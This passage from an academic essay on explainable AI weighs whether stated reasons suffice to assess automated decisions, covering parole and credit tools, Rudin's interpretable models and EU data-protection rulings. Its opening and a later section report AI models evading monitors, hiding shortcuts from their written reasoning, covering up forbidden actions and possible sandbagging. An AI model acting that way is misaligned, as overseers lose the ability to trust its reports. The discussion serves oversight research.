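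The most promising approach is to change the situation in ways that would affect the model's behaviour if it were deceiving the monitor, but not if it were acting out of habit. An experimenter could tell the loan model that nobody is monitoring it any more, or that the copy making the decisions already has every applicant's nationality. If the model keeps writing the same harsh summaries, it probably has a habit. If it starts to mention nationality in the first case and drops the harsh language in the second, a plan to get round the monitor becomes a better explanation. She would need to try several such changes, because a model could have a separate habit for any one of them, and she would have to assume that it believed her.

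## Whether reasons are enough to assess an automated decision

People usually judge an official's decision by the reasons the official gives. A judge who refuses bail might explain that she believed the defendant would flee, and an appeal court can consider whether this was a good reason without knowing how her brain reached the decision. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that automated decisions generally need only the same kind of explanation. They support a legal right to an explanation, but object to the double standard of requiring a machine to reveal its inner workings when a person only has to give reasons.

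Draft guidelines from the IEEE, an engineering association, asked developers to make a system's logic and rules available to overseers if possible. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to use AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues had these proposals in mind, and think that no human official could meet such a standard.

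### How well do people explain their decisions?

A loan officer may like a well-dressed applicant within seconds and think of financial reasons afterwards. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence and the weight she gave each, but she cannot explain how her brain arrived at those weights. Judges sometimes decide what outcome would be fair and then search for a precedent to support it. Research on prejudicial publicity suggests that it affects judges about as much as jurors. Appeals do not always help, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

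Zerilli and colleagues question whether having to justify their views to each other makes committees better. The paper cites a 1978 experiment in which people tried to jump the queue for a photocopier. They succeeded more often if they added "because I have to make copies", which gave no reason to let them go first.

This is good evidence that people's reasons are a poor record of how they decide, but weaker evidence that such reasons are good enough to assess a decision. Landlords who turned away Black tenants could give respectable reasons, which is why investigators sent pairs of testers instead of asking landlords to explain themselves. If human reasons are as unreliable as Zerilli and colleagues believe, we could also remove the double standard by asking more of officials.

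They accept that some decisions call for more scrutiny than others, but think this should depend on what is at stake and not on who decides. One objection is that a single program may rule over millions of people, and they answer that a supreme court does too. Another is that nobody can punish a program. They answer that people need the threat of punishment only because they have motives that lead them astray.

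They make an exception if machines become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. A stricter standard for machines would then probably be justified, because regulators should get the best out of them. The Psychologist reports on a team of researchers who consider the same possibility but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people, whom "we delude ourselves to understand", could harm society. The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate accuracy from transparency. A regulator could require a machine to make fewer mistakes than a person without requiring that anyone understand each decision.

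### What makes an explanation good enough

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues more precisely that an explanation is often sufficient if it is brief, is given in terms of beliefs and goals, and allows people to predict what the system will do. By "sufficient" he means that someone who knows the field could use the explanation to judge whether the decision was justified, and might well find that it was not.

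He gives the example of a town council that bans tall buildings. The council could scan its members' brains during the vote, but the public would learn more from a statement that it wanted to protect the local recreation grounds and believed the ban was necessary. Prediction provides a check on such statements, because the council's real reasons should lead to the same decision if events were replayed. But prediction alone is not enough, because a perfect simulation of the council would predict its votes without explaining them.

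Zerilli does not require the beliefs attributed to a system to match anything inside it. He follows Dennett, who treats a belief as part of whatever interpretation best predicts behaviour. Zerilli suggests that predictions based on these beliefs should be at least as accurate as those based on the reasons human officials give. He admits that it may be impossible to measure how accurate predictions from officials' reasons are, so his standard is hard to apply.

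Zerilli and colleagues give examples of suitable explanations, taken from work by Reuben Binns and others on car insurance. A driver who does not get the cheapest price could learn which facts raised or lowered her predicted risk, or that she would have qualified if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. She could also learn how many drivers of her age qualified, or hear about a similar customer who had an accident. Zerilli and colleagues prefer the first two, which are input-output explanations and do not mention beliefs. The insurer could add that its program believes night driving is dangerous, but this would not help the driver predict her next quote.

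### An 18-year-old applies for parole

Zerilli's main example is a neural network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending from 80 inputs. It has three hidden layers, with 10, 40 and 4 units. He treats the facts about a prisoner as beliefs that someone feeds into the network, and the patterns it learned in training as beliefs that are built in. He suggests that the built-in beliefs might, very roughly, include these:

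- If the offence is more serious than *m* and the prisoner is older than *b*, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner has more than *n* episodes on his record, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner has behaved well, the risk is low. Otherwise it is high.

Seriousness runs from 1 to 10, *m* is 8 and *b* is 21. An 18-year-old first offender who committed a category 7 offence and has behaved well is low risk under the first rule, since 7 is not more than 8 and 18 is not more than 21. He is also low risk under the second rule, as long as *n* is at least 1, and under the third. Anyone who knows the rules can predict the rating without knowing about the 54 hidden units.

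The example works smoothly because all three rules agree. But a well-behaved 30-year-old first offender with a category 9 offence is high risk by the first rule and low risk by the other two. The network will rate him high if one bad sign is enough, or low if it follows the majority of the rules. Three rules with two possible results each can combine in eight ways, and all three agree in only two of them. Zerilli calls the example simplistic and warns that such rules may hold only for particular decisions and may contradict each other elsewhere. In that case, a prisoner who knows the rules may still be unable to predict his rating, and the explanation fails the test of prediction.

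He also cites Dressel and Farid's formula as evidence that a defendant's age and previous convictions are enough to predict COMPAS's ratings, but the formula matched COMPAS only in how accurately it predicted new arrests.

His argument is more convincing when a belief is obviously objectionable. If the tool associated crime with Hispanic heritage, or with having a brother convicted for picketing with his union, a prisoner who learned this could challenge the rating in court without knowing anything else about the network. Similarly, a program that takes snow as a sign of a wolf is clearly using a bad reason, however it detects the snow. Even the invented parole rules are open to a useful objection. A parole officer would probably notice that the first one treats older prisoners as riskier, whereas COMPAS tends to give higher scores to the young.

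### A tool with hardly any desires

Explaining an action usually takes a goal as well as a belief. Zerilli admits that a parole tool's goals are almost trivial. A thermostat acts to restore the temperature when someone opens a window, and a chess program plays to win whatever its opponent does. But a parole tool just reproduces the kind of answers it learned in training, so stating its goal comes close to just describing what it does.

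He argues that the goal still matters. Suppose a man believes that certain facts about prisoners are linked to reoffending. To predict what he will do, we also need to know that he sits on a parole board and wants to judge the risk accurately. If he were corrupt and had a secret connection to one of the prisoners, his beliefs about reoffending would be a poor guide to his vote. The tool has no such motives, so it is always safe to assume that it will act on its beliefs.

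But the tool's goal is the same for every prisoner, so it cannot explain why one got a high rating and another a low one. The explanation has to come from the tool's beliefs, and each belief is a rule connecting inputs to a rating. "The tool believes that prisoners with long records are dangerous" and "the tool gives high ratings to prisoners with long records" lead to the same predictions. Zerilli can accept this, because he allows that other brief and accurate explanations may work just as well. He is then mainly defending short explanations that let people predict decisions, whether or not they mention beliefs.

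He also lists situations in which people need a deeper explanation:

- The explanation by beliefs and goals does not predict the system's behaviour reliably.
- The system is so simple that it hardly makes decisions at all. A full explanation is then easy to give, and people can reasonably expect one.
- The reason is clear but makes no sense to experts. One medical system associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. Sometimes nobody can find such a third factor, and then even a detailed explanation of the system may not settle whether to trust it.
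- The system has malfunctioned, or engineers want to control or improve it.

These exceptions cover a large share of the cases where people ask for an explanation. A prisoner who suspects a mistake in his score does not yet know whether his case is an exception.

### A crash caused by a false belief

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard in two kinds of situation. Their example of the first kind is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 Max, had an automatic system that adjusted the angle of its nose. A faulty sensor gave the wrong angle, so the system pushed the nose down.

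An intentional explanation would be that the system believed the nose was too high and wanted to correct it. This is true but incomplete, because it omits the design's heavy reliance on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that engineers can inspect and change a program's design much more easily than anyone can a brain. They think this control makes people more responsible for what programs do than for what other people do, and that we should therefore ask more of programs by default.

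Zerilli can reply that his list of exceptions includes malfunctions. Attributing a false belief to the system also helps an investigator, who will ask where the belief came from and soon trace it to the sensor. But given the angle it received, the system did roughly what it should have done. Zerilli's account tends to hide the decision that most needs assessing, which is the engineers' choice to give one sensor so much influence. We cannot judge that choice by the system's own reasons.

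Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy and machines do not. This may be the simplest argument for a double standard. Scanning a judge's brain would be an unacceptable invasion of privacy even if it worked, whereas inspecting a program invades nobody's privacy, although it may expose a company's trade secrets.

### Features that no belief describes

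The second situation is one in which no explanation by beliefs is available even though nothing has gone wrong. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a neural network that looks for dogs in pictures, using the colours of 1,200 pixels. One of the features it relies on might be

$$x_1^{7}\cdot\frac{1}{x_2^{3}}\cdot x_4\cdot\sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

where each *x* is the colour of a pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". It may be true that the network would have found a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but in the next picture the colour of that pixel may make no difference. They call such a network a proper black box. A separate program might produce an approximate explanation in ordinary words, but they object that nobody could check whether it captured the network's real reasons.

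This objection is too strong if it concerns what the network does. An observer who thinks the network relies on snow can remove the snow from a hundred pictures and count how many answers change. She would have to examine the formula only to learn how the network computes its answer, and Zerilli does not think people need to know this to assess a decision.

The objection holds for networks whose answers no short list of beliefs can predict. Zerilli already lists these as his first exception, and someone has to test each network to find out whether the exception applies. It is also not obvious that explaining the design would help much. Telling the owner of a lost dog that the network has twelve layers would not help him understand why it missed his dog. He might learn more from how its designers tested it, and on what kinds of dog.

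### Keeping to the reasons one gives

Peters (2022) makes a different criticism in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. He accepts that people often invent reasons after the event, but argues that they then tend to act consistently with them. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day. This gives her a motive to make experience count from then on, even if it did not influence her first decision.

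Peters finds support for this in experiments that other philosophers cite to cast doubt on the reasons people give. Researchers asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. But when shown the same two faces again later, people tended to choose the one they had defended. In a similar experiment with political opinions, the false answers still influenced people's views a week later, especially if they had given reasons for them.

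A program that explains another program does not influence the program it explains. Peters imagines a crime prediction tool that uses ethnicity, and an explanation that wrongly cites age because the two are correlated in the records. A person who claimed to be using age might start to do so, but the program's explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. Peters also worries that people will trust a machine's reasons too much, because they are used to hearing reasons from people who can be held to what they say.

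The argument works better for the next applicant than for the one just rejected. If the manager turned him down for his accent but told him it was for lack of experience, her later consistency doesn't help him. The people in the face experiment also gave false explanations of their first choice, however faithfully they kept to them afterwards. A program that never changes is consistent without making commitments. If tests have shown that an explanation predicts its decisions, it will keep predicting them in similar cases. Peters acknowledges that nobody had directly compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict.

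An organisation can also make the commitment that its program cannot. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate about public law, argues for keeping the existing human standard for official decisions that rely on AI. The agency then remains fully responsible for the decision, and people can question it in ordinary language. If a bank tells a customer that it refused her because of her debts, a regulator could require the bank to change its program if the program does not treat debts that way. As long as somebody checks the program, this would supply the pressure that Peters finds missing.

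### Replacing the black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models people can understand directly, instead of producing separate explanations for opaque ones. If an explanation agrees with the original model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the person reading it cannot tell whether it is wrong about hers.

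An explanation can also predict well but name the wrong cause. Suppose a parole tool uses age and criminal record but not race. Race is correlated with both, so "this person is high risk because he is Black" might predict the tool's ratings fairly well. Zerilli agrees that this explanation would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted accurately. This seems too generous. He has just argued that a belief about Hispanic heritage would be enough to challenge a rating in court, so it matters a great deal whether the tool really has that belief.

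His own condition can deal with the problem if people apply it strictly, which means the predictions should hold for altered records as well as ordinary ones. If a tester changes a prisoner's race but leaves his age and criminal record the same, the explanation that cites race predicts a new rating, but the tool gives the old one.

For parole, Rudin has a more direct solution. Her example is a complete model for predicting arrest within two years:

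- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A computer found these rules in data from Broward County, and they are about as accurate there as COMPAS. The method, CORELS, looks for the list of rules that minimises

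$$\frac{\text{wrong predictions}}{\text{number of people}}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects the predictions for at least 1% of the people. Finding the best list is hard in general, but CORELS found this one in under a minute.

Zerilli's 18-year-old does worse under this model. If he is male, it predicts an arrest, despite his good behaviour and clean record. A woman with the same history would get the opposite prediction. Many people will think this unfair, and they can say exactly why, because the model uses only three pieces of information. This also makes it less vulnerable to the kind of mistake that affected Glenn Rodríguez. Rudin points out that COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of assessments will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3%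 when there are only three pieces.

Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and convictions, simple models are not generally less accurate. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the results helped her team more than the choice of method, because they could find and correct errors in the data. She suggests a rule against using a black box for certain important decisions if an understandable model does equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate an understandable model would be.

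For credit and parole, this seems a better answer than Zerilli's. A prisoner has little reason to accept a simple approximation of a complicated tool if a simple tool would be just as accurate. Rudin wrote that she had not yet found an important decision that needed a complete black box. But people now use language models for a much wider range of work, and nobody has found a simple replacement for much of it, such as holding a conversation or writing a computer program.

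### When the system writes its own reasons

Zerilli saw no problem in assuming good faith in supervised systems, which learn from examples labelled with the right answers, because he thought they were "not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". This still seems right for a network that only returns a risk score, although its owner may be dishonest.

Assessing a decision by its reasons alone is much less safe for agents built on language models than for a parole tool. Developers train many of these agents partly by reinforcement, and an agent may try several ways to finish a task when the first one fails. Its goals are therefore less trivial than a parole tool's and more useful for explaining its behaviour. But unlike a parole tool, an agent also writes its own reasons, which may be incomplete or false.

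In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention what influenced their answers in their written reasoning. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Someone relying on the written reasoning in these cases would usually have got a wrong idea of why the model chose its answer.

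Later that year METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported more encouraging results for harder hints. When a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, its reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. Written reasons may therefore be more reliable for a complicated plan than for a simple prejudice, such as a preference for younger applicants, which requires no calculation.

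Training can make a model's stated reasons less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone who relied on the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025, when a model they penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it.

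None of these experiments proves that a model meant to deceive anyone. The model at Google may simply have lost the habit of mentioning shortcuts, just as the model that summarised loan applications may have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, which is harder to explain by habit. Developers no longer assume good faith either, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests.

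The motive matters less to Zerilli's argument than whether the reasons predict what a system will do, and deception is only one way reasons can fail to do so. Yamin and colleagues found that models' medical decisions contained information missing from the probabilities the models stated, but the models need not have been hiding it.

Language models also complicate Peters's contrast between people and machines. He had in mind one program that decides and another that explains, but a language model does both. It often writes its reasons before its decision, so they can influence what it does next. Kutasov and colleagues greatly reduced misbehaviour in one test by training a model on good conduct together with the reasons for it. But the accident at Google shows that pressure on the reasons can change the reasons more than the conduct. People react to criticism in that way too, but a model is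 even less bound by the reasons it gave, since it normally starts a new conversation without any memory of what it said in the last one.

A model's lack of memory also makes its reasons easier to test than a person's. If a model's stated reason for rejecting an applicant is lack of experience, an examiner can add five years of experience to the application and run it many times in new conversations. If the model doesn't detect the test and still rejects the applicant at the same rate, lack of experience was probably not what mattered. No court can make a judge forget a case and decide it again with one fact changed. Requiring a model's reasons to pass this test would therefore be a double standard, but the test would use Zerilli's own criterion of prediction and wouldn't require inspecting the model's internals.

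## What explanations are required to do, and which requirements can be met from outside

Researchers in explainable AI have never agreed on one thing that every explanation must do, because people want explanations for such different purposes. Suppose a model rejects a job application and gives lack of experience as the reason. An examiner who adds five years of experience to the application wants to know whether that reason was true. The applicant may care more about what would get him the next job, and the developers about what to fix.

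### Four questions about the same program

Zednik sorts these demands with a scheme from David Marr, who studied human vision and in 1982 distinguished three levels of explanation for systems that process information. The computational level covers what the system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does this, and the implementational level covers where in the hardware this happens.

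For a lending program, the answer to "what" is the risk score it gives for each combination of income, date of birth and address. The answer to "why" connects those scores with the world, for example by showing that the program tracks a real link between income and repayment. The answer to "how" describes the steps from those inputs to the score. Zednik imagines the program sorting applicants into categories of its own and putting the victim of an old fraud in one that roughly matches foolhardiness. The answer to "where" identifies the chips that run the program.

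A bank teller mostly needs to know what a loan-scoring program does. A back-office colleague who receives a score of 0.794 needs to know that it means a high risk of default, which Zednik counts as part of "why". Applicants, regulators and the former customers whose loans the program learned from also ask why. Usually, only developers ask how and where. People can find out what a system does and why by "looking out" at its surroundings, and need to look inside only for how and where. On this view, most of these people could get the explanations they need without anyone examining the program's internal workings.

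Zednik illustrates the difference between "what" and "why" with a story, probably untrue, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It sorted the pictures correctly, but only because the friendly tanks were photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. Zednik suggests exposing this with a method that traces the answer back through the network's connections to the parts of the picture responsible for it. That method requires access to the network's internals, even though the question is about tanks and weather. A tester without such access could paste a cloudy sky behind a friendly tank and see whether the network labels it an enemy.

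Some questions about how a system works cannot be answered from its inputs and outputs alone. Zednik describes research by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues on networks that work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could finish each bracket before using it, which gives −1, then 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Or it could keep a running total and flip the signs where needed, which gives 3, then 6, then −1. Both strategies always reach the same answer, so a list of sums and answers cannot show which one a network uses, though its mistakes might offer a hint. But just after reading the 3, a network should hold −1 if it follows the first strategy and 6 if it follows the second. The researchers trained a second network to read such values from the first one's internal activity, and the readings fitted the running total better.

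Some "where" questions matter to people who aren't engineers. An applicant may want to know which country a company stores her data in, because that determines which laws protect it, and she can find out by asking the company.

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, start from people's goals instead of their jobs. They argue that people affected by a system can usually change at most its inputs, so they need to know which inputs make a difference. Users need to know what the system is for and under what conditions it works. Engineers need to know its internal causes because they want to change them. An input-output explanation meets the need of affected people, and a design explanation meets that of users. Zhou and Danks add that a company can provide both without revealing trade secrets, and that with the methods of the time, deep networks were almost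 never intelligible in the engineers' sense.

People affected by a decision can have other goals, though. Glenn Rodríguez wanted somebody to correct a mistake, and another prisoner might want to stop the parole board from using the tool at all. Zhou and Danks accept that one person may have the goals of several groups and that their list may be incomplete. It is probably better to sort explanations by task than by recipient.

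Zhou and Danks also accept that a false statement can make a system more intelligible if it helps someone reach her goals. A simplified account of a face recognition program does its user no harm if it is wrong only about conditions she will never meet. This seems right for users, but the principle would be risky for rejected applicants, because the bank would choose the falsehood and its goals differ from theirs.

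### What people look for in an explanation

In 2019 Tim Miller, a computer scientist, reviewed more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He concluded that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't mention the alternative.

Miller gives the example of a program that identifies a creature in a picture as a spider. Someone who asks why it did not say "beetle" should be told that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six. Someone who points out that an octopus also has eight legs should be told instead that the program's job is to classify arthropods. The first answer is an input-output explanation and the second is a design explanation, although the two questions sound almost the same. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan may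 wonder why it did not approve the loan, why it did not offer her a smaller one, or why it approved her brother's. A counterfactual explanation answers only one of these questions, so its writer has to know which one she meant.

Miller also found that people choose one or two causes from a long list, often the unusual ones. This is why people don't usually explain a house fire by the oxygen in the air. They find a cause more satisfying than a statistic, and they adapt an explanation to what the listener already knows. By these standards, a list of twenty weights is a poor explanation even if every weight is correct. But a bank that is allowed to choose two causes out of twenty can choose the two that are least embarrassing to it.

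In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Its intended audience should be able to understand these explanations. The explanations should correctly reflect why or how the system produced the output. Finally, the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its answer.

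NIST separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. An outsider can check an explanation only against what the system does. NIST's last principle, that a system should recognize cases it was not designed for, needs an explanation of the system's purpose together with one of its inputs and outputs. For example, the makers of a program that identifies birds have to say that it is only for birds, and a tester can then show it an apple to see whether it reports that it found no bird.

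Miller's conclusions come mostly from research on how people explain things to each other. In a 2025 study, Balint Gyevnar and colleagues tested some of the same ideas on self-driving cars. They asked 54 people to explain what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenarios, and 382 people to judge the explanations. Some explanations gave the car's purpose, such as changing lanes to reach an exit. Others gave a mechanism, or were counterfactual, saying what the car would have done in different circumstances. People rated explanations by purpose significantly higher than counterfactual ones, and the more an explanation seemed to be about purpose, the higher they rated it. In an earlier version of the study, it made no difference whether a person or a computer was driving.

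This is good evidence that people like intentional explanations of cars, but it doesn't show that the explanations were true, because the participants judged how good they seemed. The result also may not extend to credit scores. A self-driving car has a destination and several ways to get there, so its goal explains a lot of what it does.

People do not always prefer the explanation that helps them most. In 2015 Jeamin Koo and colleagues put drivers in a simulator with a car that sometimes braked by itself and announced it beforehand. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better, and drivers preferred this message. Those who heard both drove most safely but felt worse. In 2009 Brian Lim and colleagues gave more than 200 people various explanations of a system and tested how well they understood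 it. Those who read why the system had behaved as it did understood it better than those who read why it had not behaved in some other way. This result counts against reading Miller's review to mean that spelling out the contrast always helps.

### Seven requirements

The table compares seven common reasons for wanting an explanation with the three kinds of explanation available from outside.

| Requirement | Design explanation | Input-output explanation | Intentional explanation |
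|---|---|---|---|
| Contest a decision | Helps to attack the rule | Helps to attack the inputs and their effect | Helps if an agent acted on false information |
| Change the outcome | Hints at most | Yes, while the rule stays the same | Rarely |
| Check fairness | Shows which standard the makers chose | Yes, with many cases and their outcomes | No |
| Justify the rule | Yes, if it lists the features used | Reveals bad features | No |
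| Predict behaviour | Under normal conditions | For cases like those tested | For capable agents in new situations |
| Repair a fault | Shows what should have happened | Narrows down the cause | Traces some errors to false information |
| Detect a hidden goal | No | Sometimes | Suggests what to test |

To contest a decision, a person needs something to object to, such as a wrong input or the rule itself. If an input is wrong, she has to show that correcting it would change the result, and an input-output explanation shows this. If she objects to the rule, she needs to know its purpose and the evidence for it. An intentional explanation adds little when the system is a scoring formula, but if an agent cancels her insurance, she can learn from "it believed that you had not paid" that she should send the receipt. She also needs somebody with the power to test the explanation, because a made-up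 reason can fit a single decision perfectly.

Counterfactual explanations are best suited to helping a person change the outcome, provided that they name something the person can change. Knowing that the bank wants to avoid defaults may suggest to the applicant that she should pay off some debt, but not how much. The counterfactual advice may no longer hold if the bank retrains its program before she applies again, so she may meet every condition in the letter and still be refused.

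Checking whether a tool is fair between groups requires data on many decisions and usually a record of what happened afterwards. ProPublica could check COMPAS this way without knowing its formula. But its dispute with Northpointe was about which kind of error rate should be equal across groups, and further testing would not have settled that. The makers of a tool have to say which standard they chose and defend it. Beliefs and goals are irrelevant to this check, because a tool can make more mistakes about one group even if no hostile belief can be attributed to it.

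Whether the rule is justified depends mainly on its design. Design publicity gives the public most of what it needs, but it does not show which features the program relies on. If the bank does not disclose them, only testing will reveal them. The system's goal cannot justify the rule, because a program can be a sensible way to pursue a bad goal.

Which explanation predicts best depends on the system and on how unusual the next case is. For a parole tool, a good summary of past inputs and outputs is enough. For an agent whose user's train has just been cancelled, nobody has a record of this exact situation, and the best guess is that the agent will look for another way to get the user there. All such predictions assume that the system behaves the same way during testing as it does in use.

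Outside explanations help least with repair. A tester can show engineers where to look by demonstrating that an error disappears when she replaces one sensor's reading, but somebody still has to change the system. Changing it does not always require understanding the mechanism. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour in Claude without fully understanding why some of their methods worked, but they controlled the training, which no outsider does.

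A hidden goal won't appear in the published design, but an auditor can guess at one and create conditions in which it would change the model's behaviour. Finding the predicted behaviour is strong evidence of that goal, but a failure to find it is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden goal, because the auditor may have guessed the wrong one or the model may have recognised the test. The *AuditBench* results show that inside access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find a hidden goal either.

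### Is a good track record enough?

Some philosophers think that, for many purposes, people should ask for proof that a system works rather than an explanation of how it works. The ethicist Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it relieved pain, and lithium is an effective treatment for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to harmful treatments. London therefore wanted regulators to require careful testing of a medical program for a particular task instead of an explanation of how it works.

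*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) develops a general theory along these lines, called computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. A record of past success is not enough to show this, so Durán also looks at how people specified, coded, used and maintained the algorithm, at the scientific practice around it, and at whether a competent community accepts its results. He compares this to trust in a microscope, which depends on the laws of optics, the user's skill and the judgement of other scientists.

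Durán's example of an unreliable algorithm is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well it separated the two groups. This score is the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen criminal as more criminal than a randomly chosen non-criminal. Durán misreads it as meaning that the network was right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained the network again, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had clearly learned something from the real labels.

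Durán argues that transparency would not help here. Somebody could trace exactly how the network got from the distance between a man's eyes to the label "criminal" and still have no reason to believe the label. There is no scientific ground for inferring criminality from a face, and under computational reliabilism, this counts against the algorithm.

Durán is right that a trace of the calculation would not justify the label, but an explanation might have discredited it. In 2017 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov pointed out that, in the examples Wu and Zhang published, the non-criminals seemed to be smiling slightly and the criminals frowning. Anybody able to run the network could submit two photographs of the same man, one smiling and one not, and compare the results. Durán concedes in a note that a defender of post-hoc explanation could argue along these lines.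 Explaining a system and establishing its reliability are less separate than his contrast suggests, because knowing what a network relies on is one of the better ways to judge whether its success will last.

Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard object to London's argument even in medicine. They point out that patients benefit from an accurate program only if doctors and patients interpret its results well. If people misunderstand or ignore an opaque program, a slightly less accurate one that they understand could save more lives.

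The comparison with aspirin is also less convincing outside medicine. A patient wants the same result as her doctor, can usually tell whether the pain has gone, and may refuse the pill. A prisoner cannot refuse his risk score, and people dispute whether new arrests are the right measure of the score's success. Even if the tool is right 95% of the time, a prisoner who thinks it is wrong about him will not be reassured, and will want to know what he can say to the parole board.

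Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, takes a position in between. He thinks explanations have two purposes: to give the people affected by decisions good grounds for trust, and to let officials who use a program make up their own minds. He thinks there is a duty to provide them, but that accuracy may outweigh it in medical diagnosis, and speed in an emergency. Anyone who sets the duty aside needs a good reason, and Cheon thinks whether doing so is legitimate depends on whether the people affected accept it, which is a much easier condition to meet in a hospital than in a prison.

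### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. When a company makes such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score to decide whether to do business with the person, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

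It was unclear how much this information had to explain until February 2025, when the CJEU settled much of the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

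An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have been given the same value. He also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used, even if the calculation is complicated. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and it held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit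 profile like CK's, it added, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

That last suggestion describes an input-output explanation, and a counterfactual would be a natural way to provide one. The ruling does not require counterfactuals or guarantee that they will always be enough. A statement that CK would have got the contract with a higher income would not tell her which other facts the agency had used. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), she must also be able to understand how the agency used those facts. This goes a little further than Zednik, who thought the GDPR covered which factors contributed to a decision but not how the company calculated the result. A list of the data used, together with a few well-chosen counterfactuals, would probably satisfy the judgment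 without a description of the program's internals.

The explanation must be true. The bouncer's excuse would break the law because it describes a rule he does not apply. If a company says that a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An official can therefore inspect the material on behalf of a person who has no inside access. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. For checking a counterfactual, permission to run the program would be more useful than a copy of the formula.

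### The EU's AI Act

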